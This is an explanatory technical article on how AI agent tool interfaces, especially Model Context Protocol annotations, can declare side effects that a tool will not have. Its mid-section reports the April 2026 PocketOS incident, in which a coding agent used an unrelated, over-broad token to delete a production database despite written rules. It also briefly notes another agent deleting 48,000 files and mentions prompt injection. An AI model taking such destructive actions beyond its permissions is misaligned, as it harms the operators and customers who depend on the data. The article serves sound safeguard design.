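# Declaring forbidden side effects in tool interfaces for autonomous agents

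## What a tool interface tells an agent and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. The model itself can only produce text, so to read a file, query a database or send an email, it calls a tool, which is a function that another program runs. Every tool has an interface, which is a short, machine-readable description of what the tool is for and which arguments it takes.

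Interfaces usually omit what else happens when the tool runs. A tool that files a document may also notify six colleagues or overwrite an older copy. Programmers call these side effects, meaning any change a call makes to the world, or any information it passes on, beyond returning its result. An interface could also include a declared non-effect, a statement that calling the tool will not cause a named kind of effect. Whether tool interfaces should include declared non-effects, and how far these can be enforced, are open questions.

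Function signatures in most programming languages have the same gap. They give the types of the arguments and result but leave side effects to the documentation. But a programmer chooses a function in advance and can read its source or try it on test data. An agent chooses its tools during a task, sometimes from a server whose code nobody on the user's side has seen, and has to rely mostly on the description.

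### How a tool call works

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. In MCP's *Architecture overview*, the host is the AI application the user runs, such as a coding assistant, and a server is a program that offers tools, on the same machine or across the network.

The host first asks each server for a list of its tools, then merges the lists into one registry and gives it to the model. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. This request has no effect by itself, since the model never runs anything on its own, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses. The host forwards the request to the right server, which runs its code. The host then adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it before writing more.

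In a single call, the model controls only the choice of tool and arguments. The server's code handles everything after that, and the model sees only what the server includes in the result.

Here is a definition for a tool that moves a project's files to an archive:

```json
{
  "name": "archive_project",
  "description": "Move a project's files to the archive",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
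    "properties": {
      "project_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The project to archive"
      }
    },
    "required": ["project_id"]
  }
}
```

A server that checks calls against the input schema will reject one that lacks a required `project_id` or supplies a number where the schema requires a string. Under the Model Context Protocol's current tool specification, *Tools* (2026), a server may also publish an output schema, and its structured results must then conform to it. Neither schema constrains what else the code does while handling the call. "Archived 214 files" is a valid reply even if the server also messaged every member of the project.

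Having a person approve the call is only a partial safeguard. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call and that the host show the arguments before sending them. This will catch an agent that is about to archive the wrong project. But the dialog for `archive_project` shows only a name and an identifier, so the person approving it knows no more about the emails than the model does.

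### A running example: archive_project

Suppose a company keeps its projects on a shared drive, and a careful, well-meaning developer wrote `archive_project`. The code follows a shortcut inside the project folder and moves templates that four other projects depend on. It sends a courtesy notice to everyone on the project's member list, including an outside client. All staff can read the archive, though only the project's team could open the original folder. The interface's description is still accurate, because the files did move to the archive.

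Three declared non-effects would exclude these outcomes:

- **N1.** The call changes no file outside the project and the archive.
- **N2.** The call contacts no person or outside service.
- **N3.** The call reveals no file contents to anyone who lacked access to them.

N1, N2 and N3 are not equally easy to check. Comparing the drive before and after the call would reveal a breach of N1. A breach of N2 leaves traces in network traffic or a mail log, but if a company rents its archive from a cloud provider, N2 rules out the tool's ordinary operation. N3 is the hardest to check. The tool puts the project's own files where N1 allows, and it would breach N3 even if it notified no one, because the breach lies entirely in who can read those files from then on.

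The breaches also differ in how easily they can be repaired. Someone can move the templates back, but once the client has read the notice, nobody can undo that. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) likewise classes an effect as destructive when it cannot be undone. By that test, sending an email is destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox.

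### Who makes the declaration, who reads it, and what makes it true

N1 to N3 are still only sentences when they appear in the interface, and their reliability depends first on who wrote them. That is usually the server's developer, who knows the code best but also has a reason to make the tool look safe. The company running the host could write its own declarations for the tools it has reviewed. It has less incentive to make them look safe, but its knowledge is second-hand and goes out of date, since the protocol allows a server's list of tools to change.

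A model reads only the text that the host passes to it. The weather tool in Anthropic's *Define tools* has a name, a description and an input schema. MCP definitions can also carry annotations, optional fields that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive, but a field in the server's definition does not automatically reach the model. Kovalenko and Redchych had this problem with their own system, a simulated office in which every tool has a declared effect. The schema their first trained models saw contained the name, description and parameters, and the annotations often never reached the model. If N2 is in a separate metadata field, the model will learn of it only when the host copies it into the description or elsewhere in the prompt.

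The host, by contrast, is a conventional program, so it can act on a field whose values it recognises but can do little with a prose description. Depending on the value, it can skip a confirmation dialog, insert one, or refuse the call. In the Model Context Protocol, the host also enforces security policies and consent, which makes it the natural place to act on a declaration.

An auditor reads the declarations later and compares them with a log of the agent's calls. Kovalenko and Redchych built a program that does this automatically. It replays the recorded calls against the declarations and checks whether the user had confirmed each destructive call and whether the agent had read a record before changing it. It needs no human labels or second model as judge. This tests the agent's conduct on the assumption that the declarations are correct. An auditor of `archive_project` would also want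 to know whether the tool complied with N1, which requires a record of what the server did as well as a log of the model's requests.

A declaration may be true only because the current version of the code happens not to send email. The next release may add code that does, and the sentence in the interface will look the same. Tests can support the declaration, but only for the cases they cover. If the server runs in an environment that blocks outgoing email, N2 holds for email regardless of what the developer believed or intended.

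### Hint, instruction and restriction

The words "this tool must not contact anyone" can do three quite different jobs, and discussions of agent safety often slide between them.

Annotations are hints from the server that the host may take into account but that may be false. A March post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledges that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. The post proposes asking whether each new annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even when some servers get it wrong. An annotation that is useful only if it is true is a contract, and belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. N2 can be either, depending on how the host uses it. A host that uses N2 to sort tools in a menu loses little when it is false. A host that drops the confirmation dialog because of N2 has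 removed what may have been the last check on the basis of an unverified claim, and would have been better off without the declaration.

An instruction to the model, such as "do not notify anyone when you archive a project", affects only what the model controls. If the model also has an email tool, it may well not use it. But the code of `archive_project` will still send its own notice, because the model takes no part in running that code.

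Instructions influence even the model's own choices without fully controlling them. Kovalenko and Redchych put five rules into the text that opens each session, including one to confirm before any irreversible action, and their base model still made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends on one set of test tasks. They used small open models, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a frontier model would do the same. Whatever the model's size, an instruction also shares its attention with everything else it reads. A web page or a calendar entry can contain instructions planted by an outsider, an attack known as prompt injection, and models cannot reliably tell the planted ones from the user's.

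A restriction is a mechanism that blocks the effect. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, distinguishes restrictions from instructions. The program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and written instructions shape what the model tries to do without changing what the program allows. For N2, a restriction might mean running the archive server with no network route except to the file store. The code may still try to send its courtesy notice, but the attempt will fail. Restrictions can also act before anything runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes small programs, and a compiler rejects any program that would handle secret data with a function that can write files or reach the network.

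Restrictions also fail, usually because they cover the wrong things. For example, a rule that blocks the mail server does not stop an agent from posting a message to a chat service. But enforcing a restriction does not depend on the server's honesty or on how the model interprets a sentence. A declaration that a tool will not have some side effect becomes a contract only when some mechanism checks or enforces it.

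### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. The fullest account is by the company's founder, Crane, whose *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reports that the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. To fix the problem, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It needed an API token, a string that proves the caller has permission, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then deleted the volume with a single request, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

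According to Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, the outage lasted more than 30 hours, and customers arrived for cars at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data, though nothing the agent did made this possible. In September, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported another deletion, in which a Claude Code agent removed 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

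PocketOS did have written rules. When asked to explain its actions, the agent quoted one that forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them, and it admitted to having violated every principle it had been given. This confession, which news coverage emphasized, is weak evidence about why the agent acted, since a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation. The wording of the rule is more informative. Git is a tool for managing versions of source code, and the rule's examples are git operations such as a forced push. Deleting a storage volume plainly violates the rule's intent but arguably not its wording, because whoever wrote it had listed the irreversible acts they could think of.

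The operation's interface gave no warning either. Railway's `volumeDelete` takes one argument, the volume's identifier, which doesn't show whether the volume serves testing or live customers. The agent wrote in its explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. According to Crane, Railway also kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so the same call deleted them. Losing the backups is a side effect in the strict sense, and nobody could infer it from the operation's name and an identifier.

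The agent had the power to delete production storage, which it did not need. PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom web domains, but the token allowed every operation in the company's Railway account. The two sides disagree about the reason. Crane maintains that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted and that each one is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious and led to a token with "more access than the work required". On either account, the token broke the rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the powers its task needs. Odersky and colleagues observe that coding agents often get access to an entire project directory,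 including stored keys and credentials, so it was not unusual that the agent could find the token.

A declared non-effect on `volumeDelete` probably would not have helped, because the agent never saw that operation as a tool with a published interface. It typed a web request into a command line. A command line is itself a tool, but it can change any file and contact any service that its user can, so no developer could truthfully attach N1 or N2 to it. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement has to be built into the token system and the code that handles destructive requests. Railway has since changed that code so that a deletion through the API takes effect only after 48 hours, as it already did on the company's dashboard. The customer can undo the deletion until then, regardless of what the agent had read or guessed.

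## How to state that a tool will not do something

The written rule at PocketOS forbade irreversible git commands, but the agent deleted the database with a web request. A rule such as "on the hosting account you may add and remove web domains and nothing else" would have prohibited that request even if nobody had foreseen it. Tool designers can likewise either list the effects a tool will not have, or list every effect it may have and exclude the rest.

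### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Write $\mathit{effects}(t)$ for the set of all effects that tool $t$ may have, over every call anyone could make. A forbidden list $F$ is the claim that the tool has none of the effects in $F$:

$$\mathit{effects}(t) \cap F = \emptyset$$

A permitted list $A$ is the claim that the tool has no effects outside $A$:

$$\mathit{effects}(t) \subseteq A$$

Suppose a company recognises four kinds of effect: reading, writing and deleting files, and sending email. For a tool that should only read and write, the permitted list $A$ is {read, write} and the forbidden list $F$ is {delete, email}. The two lists exclude the same tools, because a tool that never deletes or emails can only read and write. They agree whenever $F$ contains every recognised effect that $A$ leaves out.

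Then the company adopts a chat service, which adds a fifth effect, chat, to the vocabulary, and nobody edits the declarations. The next release of the tool posts each project's name to a public channel, so its effects are now {read, write, chat}. The release still complies with the forbidden list, because none of these effects is in $F$, but it violates the permitted list, because chat is not in $A$.

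A permitted list errs in the other direction, by ruling out harmless effects that its author left out. If the new release only updated a counter of how often staff use the tool, it would still violate the list, and someone would have to review the change. This is a nuisance, but any check against the list will reveal the omission, which is not true of a forbidden list.

Broad categories narrow the gap. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for linking the security controls around an agent, treats two actions as equivalent when they have the same effects. Email, web requests, a browser, a shell and a second agent can all carry the same data out of a company, so a rule has to cover the class of effect rather than name one tool. N2 is broad enough that "contacts no person or outside service" covered chat before the company had any. But someone still has to classify chat as contact. If the developer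 classifies it as writing, because a post adds a row to the chat service's database, both the forbidden list and the permitted list will let it through.

Some lists of a tool's effects do not rule out other effects. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a language model to infer tool contracts from documentation and execution records. Each contract lists preconditions, produced effects, a risk label and an optional cost, which a filter uses to show the agent only the tool it needs next. The inferred contracts work well for this purpose. An agent using them completed 98.0% of 102 test tasks, against 99.0% with the reference contracts. But the produced effects cover what the tool achieves, without excluding anything else it might do. The system also accepts only terms from a fixed vocabulary, so an unexpected email could not appear in a contract unless somebody had already defined a term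 for it.

### The frame problem

Artificial intelligence researchers met this difficulty when they tried to make programs deduce what would be true after an action. McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, defines the frame problem as how to avoid stating everything an action leaves unchanged, and traces it to a paper he wrote with Hayes in 1969. In his example, blocks can be moved and painted. A rule that gives a block's position after a move leaves open whether the move also changed its color, so the program needs further statements that moving preserves color and painting preserves position. With $n$ actions and $m$ changeable facts, there may be up to $n \times m$ such statements. A server with 20 tools, in an office with 500 kinds of record, could need 10,000, nearly all of them obvious.

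In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed instead that a reasoner assume by default that a fact still holds after an action unless something known about the action implies otherwise. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the proposal remained untested and suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it. The default is a rule for drawing conclusions from an action's description, and it does not constrain the action itself. An agent applies Reiter's default to an incomplete description when it reads "Move a project's files to the archive" and plans as though no one's inbox will change.

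Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter brought the problem into software engineering in a 1995 paper on procedure specifications. Such a specification usually has a precondition, which must hold before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which will hold afterwards. Neither rules out unnecessary changes. They proposed organizing the list by variable instead of by procedure, with each variable's entry naming the procedures that may change it. On a shared drive, the template folder would have an entry naming every tool allowed to write there. The drive's owner could maintain that entry without relying on the tools' developers.

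### Modifies clauses

Program verifiers, which try to prove that code meets its specification, mostly use a permitted list attached to each procedure. The tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java, introduces it with a class that has two counters. The specification of `increment1` states only that `counter1` goes up by one. OpenJML then cannot prove that `counter2` is still zero after a call, although the method never touches it, because it checks callers against the method's specification and not its code. An extra postcondition for `counter2` would fix this case. As a general technique it is hopeless, since a caller may be able to see any number of variables, including some that are not visible to the method. One line solves the problem:

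```java
//@ assignable counter1;
```

The `assignable` line is a frame condition, the part of a specification that states what an operation leaves unchanged. The method may assign to `counter1` and to nothing else that existed before the call. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses the keyword `modifies` for the same purpose. An example in Dafny's *Specifications* names the one field the method may write, which replaces five separate claims that a field is unchanged.

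The meaning of an omitted frame condition matters for tools because it varies by language. In JML, the notation OpenJML uses, a method with no frame condition may change everything, while in Dafny it may change nothing that already exists. Both languages also allow an explicit empty list, as does the specification syntax that Paskevich documents, where `writes {}` means that a computation modifies no mutable value. With an explicit empty list, the reader doesn't need to know the default.

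JML and Dafny combine lists of permitted changes differently. In JML, two `assignable` lines permit only what appears on both, so one line for `i` and another for `j` together permit nothing. Dafny permits whatever appears on either. If a server and the company running the host each publish a permitted list for the same tool, Dafny's rule would let the server allow an effect that the company had excluded, while JML's rule would keep both parties' exclusions.

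Verifiers also differ on whether a procedure may make a change that it later undoes. The Dafny manual forbids writing to an unlisted field even if the method restores the old value, whereas ACSL, a specification language for C, allows it. Comparing a drive before and after a call can test only the ACSL rule. That may be enough for N1, but it would miss a tool that makes a folder public for two minutes and then private again, by which time the contents have already leaked.

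Newly created objects are another gap, because Dafny always lets a method modify objects it created. Under the same rule, a tool could create a file anywhere on the drive, or a new email. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg use frame conditions that cover allocation (the creation of new objects) as well as reads and writes, and a tool's declaration needs to cover creation too.

Dafny's rule for inheritance could be useful when tools change. If a class overrides a more general method, the override's `modifies` set must be a subset of the general method's. Under the same rule, a new release of a tool could remove effects from its published list but not add any. This restriction is meant for the case *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes, in which a tool gains a new recipient or external action while its interface stays the same. The survey proposes comparing effect descriptions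 between versions and flagging new disclosures or state changes for review.

### Footprints and the frame rule

The footprint of a call is the set of resources it may read or write. In Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated office, a footprint is a pattern over the tool's arguments. `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, while `find_events` reads `event:*`, meaning any event. An argument whose value is not yet known when a program analyses the call becomes a wildcard, which makes the footprint larger. A footprint for `archive_project` might permit writes to `project:{project_id}` and `archive:{project_id}`.

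Separation logic, a method for proving properties of programs that alter data in memory, has a rule for concluding that everything outside a footprint survives. O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, explains that the frame rule got its name from the frame problem. It is

$$\frac{\{P\}\;C\;\{Q\}}{\{P * R\}\;C\;\{Q * R\}}$$

The upper line means that if program $C$ starts with memory satisfying $P$, it touches only that memory and any cells it creates while running, and if it finishes, the result satisfies $Q$. The star in $P * R$ means that memory splits into two non-overlapping parts, one satisfying $P$ and the other $R$. Under the full rule, if $C$ takes $P$ to $Q$, it also does so in a larger memory, and whatever was true of the extra part is still true afterwards. MPI-SWS's *Basics of separation logic* adds the side condition that $C$ must not modify any variable that appears in $R$,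 because the star separates memory cells but not variables.

Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification* gives a small example. A program writes 2 into cell $x$, which held 0. If a separate cell $y$ also held 0, then $y$ still holds 0 afterwards. This conclusion holds only because $x$ and $y$ cannot be two names for the same cell.

Aliases are two names for one location, and they were the main reason older methods struggled with such programs. The shortcut in the running example is an alias whose path begins with the project's name but leads to templates that belong elsewhere. If the footprint is a pattern over path names, the templates appear to lie inside it, so moving them looks legitimate. N1 therefore has to refer to the files themselves, whatever path is used to reach them.

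The frame rule also depends on a proof, required by its upper line, that $C$ stays within the memory that $P$ describes. If no such proof exists for a tool, the host has to assume that the tool's footprint is correct.

### N1 to N3 as formulas

Let $p$ be the project named in a call to `archive_project`, $s$ the state of the company's systems before the call, and $s'$ the state after it.

N1 is a footprint. If $\mathit{writes}(p)$ is the set of files that the call changes, creates or deletes, then

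$$\mathit{writes}(p) \subseteq \mathit{Project}(p) \cup \mathit{Archive}$$

The formula covers only the changes made by the call itself. The difference between $s$ and $s'$ may also include other changes, such as a colleague's edit to an unrelated file during the call. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that each call respects a formal agreement before the call can run. Its model of a tool includes outside changes during the call, such as a price moving or a hotel cancelling a booking. An auditor who compares snapshots of the drive has to exclude such changes before concluding that the tool violated the formula.

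N2 is an absent effect. With $\mathit{Contact}$ as the set of all ways of reaching a person or outside service,

$$\mathit{effects}(\texttt{archive\_project}) \cap \mathit{Contact} = \emptyset$$

The project $p$ does not appear here because the exclusion is the same for every call. If the archive is rented from a cloud provider, N2 has to become a list of permitted recipients that contains only the provider.

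N3 is a claim about information. Let $\mathit{readers}_s(d)$ be everyone who in state $s$ can open the content $d$ or has already received a copy. For every $d$ that the company's files contain before the call,

$$\mathit{readers}_{s'}(d) \subseteq \mathit{readers}_s(d)$$

Suppose five people can open the project folder and 200 can read the archive. After an ordinary move from the folder to the archive, the files have 200 readers, so N3 is false. The formula has to range over content rather than files, because a copy in a new file is still a disclosure.

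This condition still misses partial disclosures. A public index that lists "merger contract, final version" reveals that the contract exists without copying its text. Security researchers call a stricter condition noninterference. It requires that if two runs start from states that differ only in content a given person cannot open, that person sees the same thing after both. A log of one run can show a breach of N1 or N2, but it cannot show whether noninterference holds, because that depends on comparing two runs. Noninterference is also too strict for much office software. For example, an archive that displays its total size to all staff violates it, because the total includes files that most of them cannot open.

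Ciliberto and colleagues make a claim close to N3 checkable by controlling the routes the information can take. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip and may send a passport only to the designated consulate. The agreement requires the set of recipients so far to be a subset of {consulate}. Every tool that can send the passport records the recipient, and the passport's contents never reach the agent, so it cannot retype them into an email. A shared drive that people and programs use freely meets neither condition.

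### Conditions and limits

The set $\mathit{effects}(t)$ lumps all calls to a tool together, which is often too coarse. Suppose `archive_project` had an option `force` and deleted the original folder only when `force` was true. Since some calls delete, a single label for the whole tool would have to mark every call as destructive. If the effects depend on the arguments $a$, the declaration can be exact:

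$$a.\mathit{force} \neq \mathit{true} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathit{delete} \notin \mathit{effects}(t, a)$$

A host can act on a declaration that depends on the `force` argument, because it has the arguments before it forwards the call. It can ask for confirmation when `force` is true and let other calls through. The declaration has to cover calls that omit `force`, in case the server's default is true. The model can still set `force`, for example because of instructions planted in a document, so safety depends on the host's check.

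Conditions on the state of the world are harder to use. For Railway's `volumeDelete`, a useful declaration would have been "never deletes a volume that serves live customers". But a host given only an identifier would have to look up who uses the volume, and the answer could change before the deletion ran. Ciliberto and colleagues require the agent's proof to hold in every permitted state compatible with what the agent can see. If an agent could not tell a test volume from a live one, it could not prove that the deletion was safe, and the system would refuse the call.

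A set of effects can record only whether a tool spends money, so it cannot express a limit such as "spends at most 50 dollars". Declaring that limit requires a number, as in $\mathit{cost}(t, a) \leq 50$, and a definition of cost that settles whether fees and later charges count. The declaration also has to specify whether the limit applies to each call or to all calls combined, since ten calls within the limit can spend 500 dollars. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both calls succeed, and the total of 1,600 exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is not refundable.

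Ciliberto and colleagues express a limit on total spending by including past spending in the state. Their travel agreement has the clause $\mathit{spent} \leq 2000$, where $\mathit{spent}$ is the total number of euros committed so far, including fees. After a hotel booking of 900 euros, the remaining calls can commit at most 1,100. A single tool's interface can guarantee this limit only if the tool keeps the count and all the agent's spending goes through that tool.

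### Are explicit negatives worth stating?

A complete list of permitted side effects already excludes everything it omits, so adding "does not contact anyone" may seem redundant.

Leaving a side effect out of an interface is ambiguous. If the interface doesn't mention email, the tool may send none, or nobody may have considered the question. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers in July 2026, distinguishing an explicit "false" from a missing value, and found that 26.0% had no annotation at all. A protocol could assign one meaning to omissions, as the verification languages do. That would help when authors know the default and intend it. But if an author wrote a definition before the vocabulary had a term for chat messages, the missing term doesn't mean the author was ruling them out.

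An explicit negative is also easier to test and to hold a developer to. One message in the mail log refutes N2, whereas no message could refute the description "Move a project's files to the archive". Clean logs never prove N2, but the auditor knows which log to check. If the client receives a notice, a developer who published N2 has broken a promise, while one who published only the description can reply that it was accurate. This accountability matters less when the developer is anonymous and has nothing to lose from blame.

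A negative is worth stating when people would reasonably expect the effect and would mind it. N2 is informative because archive tools often do send notices. The list of things a tool does not do is endless, but most entries would be useless. Choosing which negatives to state still depends on the author's foresight, which failed at PocketOS. Harms that nobody foresaw need other methods, such as penalties during training for unnecessary changes to the environment.

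A statement that a tool will not do something is logically redundant when the permitted list is complete and covers the same subject. If $\mathit{effects}(t) \subseteq A$ and $A$ contains no form of contact, then N2 follows, and stating it adds only readability and a chance of catching a contradiction. But no list of permitted writes implies N3, as the move to the archive showed. Developers also often cannot write a complete list, because their tool calls an outside service whose code they cannot inspect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests assembling the description from program analysis, execution records and developers' statements, and marking the effects that remain uncertain. For a tool that calls such a service, an accurate permitted list may be so broad that it excludes little. The developer may still know something useful that the tool will not do, for example that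 it never passes client names to the service because its own code removes them first.

False assurance is the more serious worry. Someone who sees N1 and N2 may suppose that the author considered everything and that the rest is safe, or may take a promise for a mechanism. Trofimov and Novikov argue that contracts for tools must distinguish properties that are established, assumed and unknown, because acting on an assumption is a way of failing in its own right. This does not remove the problem, since a careless developer can write "established" too, but it gives the host something to act on. In an invented notation, a repaired version of `archive_project` might carry this declaration:

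```yaml
writes: ["project:{project_id}", "archive:{project_id}"]
writes_status: established   # each call can open only these folders
contacts: []
contacts_status: assumed     # the developer has read the code
new_readers: unknown         # nobody has compared the access lists
```

The declaration is not much longer than the one Kovalenko and Redchych ask developers to write, which has an effect label, an idempotence flag and a footprint pattern for each tool. A host could rely on `writes` if it had reason to trust the status. It would be wise to keep its confirmation dialog even though the `contacts` list is empty, and it should assume that the move may let new people see the project's files.

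## What the Model Context Protocol lets a tool declare

Since its revision of 26 March 2025, MCP has let a server attach four optional true-or-false fields to each tool: `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint`, `idempotentHint` and `openWorldHint`. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the proposal that introduced them, according to MCP Blog (2026). MCP has no field for a footprint, a list of contacts or a status such as "assumed".

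### Meanings and defaults

Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the official C# library, defines each value. A read-only tool does not create, update or delete data in any system, and has no side effects beyond using computing resources. A tool that writes is non-destructive if all its updates are additive, and idempotent if repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect on its environment. A tool is open-world if it can interact with an unpredictable or changing set of outside entities, as a web search does, and closed-world if it deals only with a fixed, well-defined domain, such as the agent's own memory.

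| Hint | Default | Value that declares a non-effect | What that value excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | true | any change to data |
| `destructiveHint` | true | false | any change that is not additive |
| `idempotentHint` | false | true | any further effect from an identical second call |
| `openWorldHint` | true | false | contact with an open-ended set of outside entities |

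Each hint has one value that means the tool does not have a particular effect and another, always the default, that means only that the effect is possible. A host should therefore assume that a tool with no annotations writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. JML treats a missing frame condition the same way.

The 16 combinations of true and false have only ten different meanings. A read-only tool makes no changes, so it doesn't matter whether changes would be destructive or repeatable. This leaves two meanings for read-only tools and eight for the rest.

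Some of the definitions also allow effects that a reader might expect them to rule out. A tool that only sends email can truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false because its updates are additive, even though its effect is destructive by Kovalenko and Redchych's test. Read-only tools can also leak information. Trofimov and Novikov found that the most common combination of hints, on 39.9% of the tools they examined, was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. A web search fits that description, and the search terms it sends to an outside company may include a client's name.

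### Annotating archive_project

The developer's first version of `archive_project` includes the shortcut, the courtesy notice and the archive that all staff can read. It moves files, so `readOnlyHint` is false. Moving files removes them from their old folder, which is more than an additive update, so `destructiveHint` is true, though a developer who reasons that nothing gets lost might choose false. A second call would find the folder empty but send the notice again, so `idempotentHint` is false. The notice goes to whoever is on the member list that day, including an outside client, so `openWorldHint` is true. These four values are the defaults, so the host should assume the same things about the flawed tool whether the developer annotates it honestly or leaves the hints blank.

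Suppose the developer then repairs the tool so that it ignores shortcuts, sends no notice and writes to an archive that only the project's team can open. Its annotations would be:

```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

Removing the notice changed the last two values, but the other two repairs, which protect the templates and the confidentiality of the files, changed none of them.

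The hints cannot express N1 because none of them specifies a resource. `destructiveHint` has the same value for a tool that can delete one project as for a tool that can delete the whole drive. Setting `readOnlyHint` to true would imply N1 by excluding all writes, but that setting would be false for a tool that moves files.

The closest a tool can come to declaring N2, which rules out contact with any person, is to set `openWorldHint` to false. But what counts as the outside world depends on the deployment. In their March 2026 post, the protocol's maintainers note that "external" could mean anything beyond the company's network or anything beyond the local machine. A tool that emails all 200 employees might count as closed-world in the first sense, but it would still breach N2.

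N3 has no approximation at all, since none of the hints concerns who can read what.

### The dispute over untrusted annotations

During the review of Hosmer's proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but asked how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. As a compromise, the specification calls all the annotations hints, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. The C# reference page is closer to Hosmer's position, since it tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

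Whether Spahr-Summers's objection holds depends on which values the host acts on. The maintainers' post gives an example of what a client might do with each hint. It could skip the confirmation dialog if `readOnlyHint` is true, and retry a failed call if `idempotentHint` is true. In both cases the server is declaring that the tool lacks some effect, and acting on that declaration is dangerous if it is false. The client could also show a warning before running a tool with a true `destructiveHint`, and scrutinize the output more closely if `openWorldHint` is true. A malicious server gains little by falsely admitting to these effects, so a host can act on these two values without trusting the server.

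But the admissions are also the defaults. A host that applies the defaults strictly already warns the user about any tool that hasn't declared otherwise, so an admission adds no information. The objection holds for that host, because everything an untrusted server could declare in these fields is either unsafe to believe or redundant. According to the post, hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. An admission does help a lax host, which would otherwise show no warning.

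The hints are more useful when the user has independent reasons to trust the server. The post contrasts a company's internal servers, whose annotations can be used to set policy, with a random server from the internet, whose annotations are informational at best. Trusting a server's developer gives more assurance that the annotations are honest than that they are accurate. The honest developer of `archive_project`, for example, could easily forget the courtesy notice when setting `openWorldHint`.

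### Would N1 to N3 qualify as annotations?

In the March post, the maintainers list five questions about a proposed annotation: what a client would do differently because of it, whether it needs trust to be useful, whether existing metadata could convey the same information, whether it helps a client reason about tools in combination, and whether it is a hint or a contract.

N1 to N3 do well on the first question, because a host could add or drop a confirmation depending on them, but badly on trust. They count as contracts rather than hints whenever a host relies on them to relax a check.

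`readOnlyHint` has the same weakness, since the post concedes that a host can't act on it when it comes from an untrusted server. Applied strictly, the test would probably have excluded `readOnlyHint` in 2025. The post's looser standard, that a hint should stay useful when some servers get it wrong, would allow N2, provided the host used it alongside other evidence.

A company could publish N1 to N3 today in a tool's existing metadata field, `_meta`, which accepts any key the company defines under its own name. A company that runs both the server and the host could add `com.example/contacts` with an empty list and program its host to read it. Hosts from other makers would ignore the key unless they were also programmed to read it. The maintainers recommend testing an idea in production this way before proposing it as an annotation.

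### Annotations for each call and for data

Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. Two of the open ones would address gaps that `archive_project` exposes.

The first concerns tools whose effects depend on their arguments. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub, who posts as SamMorrowDrums (2025), gives the example of a tool called `manage_files`, which can read and delete files. Its annotations cover every possible call, so they must mark it as destructive even when the agent is only reading a file. Users get needless confirmation dialogs, and models may avoid the tool. Under the proposal, the host could send the tool's name and the intended arguments to the server before the call. The server would return a full definition of the tool with annotations for those arguments, which would mark a read as read-only. The ordinary tool list would keep the worst-case annotations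 for hosts that don't make this request.

This would let a server express the conditional declaration for the `force` option. The server would work out the consequence, so a host would not have to know what `force` means. Morrow also hopes to extend the mechanism to permissions, though the proposal leaves that for later. GitHub's server cannot currently request access to public repositories alone when that is all a user wants, because each tool must request enough permission for everything it might do.

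The reply would still be a hint from the same server, and nothing would oblige the server to act as the reply described when the real call arrived. The server would also receive the arguments before anyone had approved the call, so a host would have to ask for approval earlier or accept the disclosure. Connor Peet of Microsoft, who generally supports the proposal, noted that the reply includes the tool's input schema again, and that a schema different from the original could invalidate the arguments the host had just sent.

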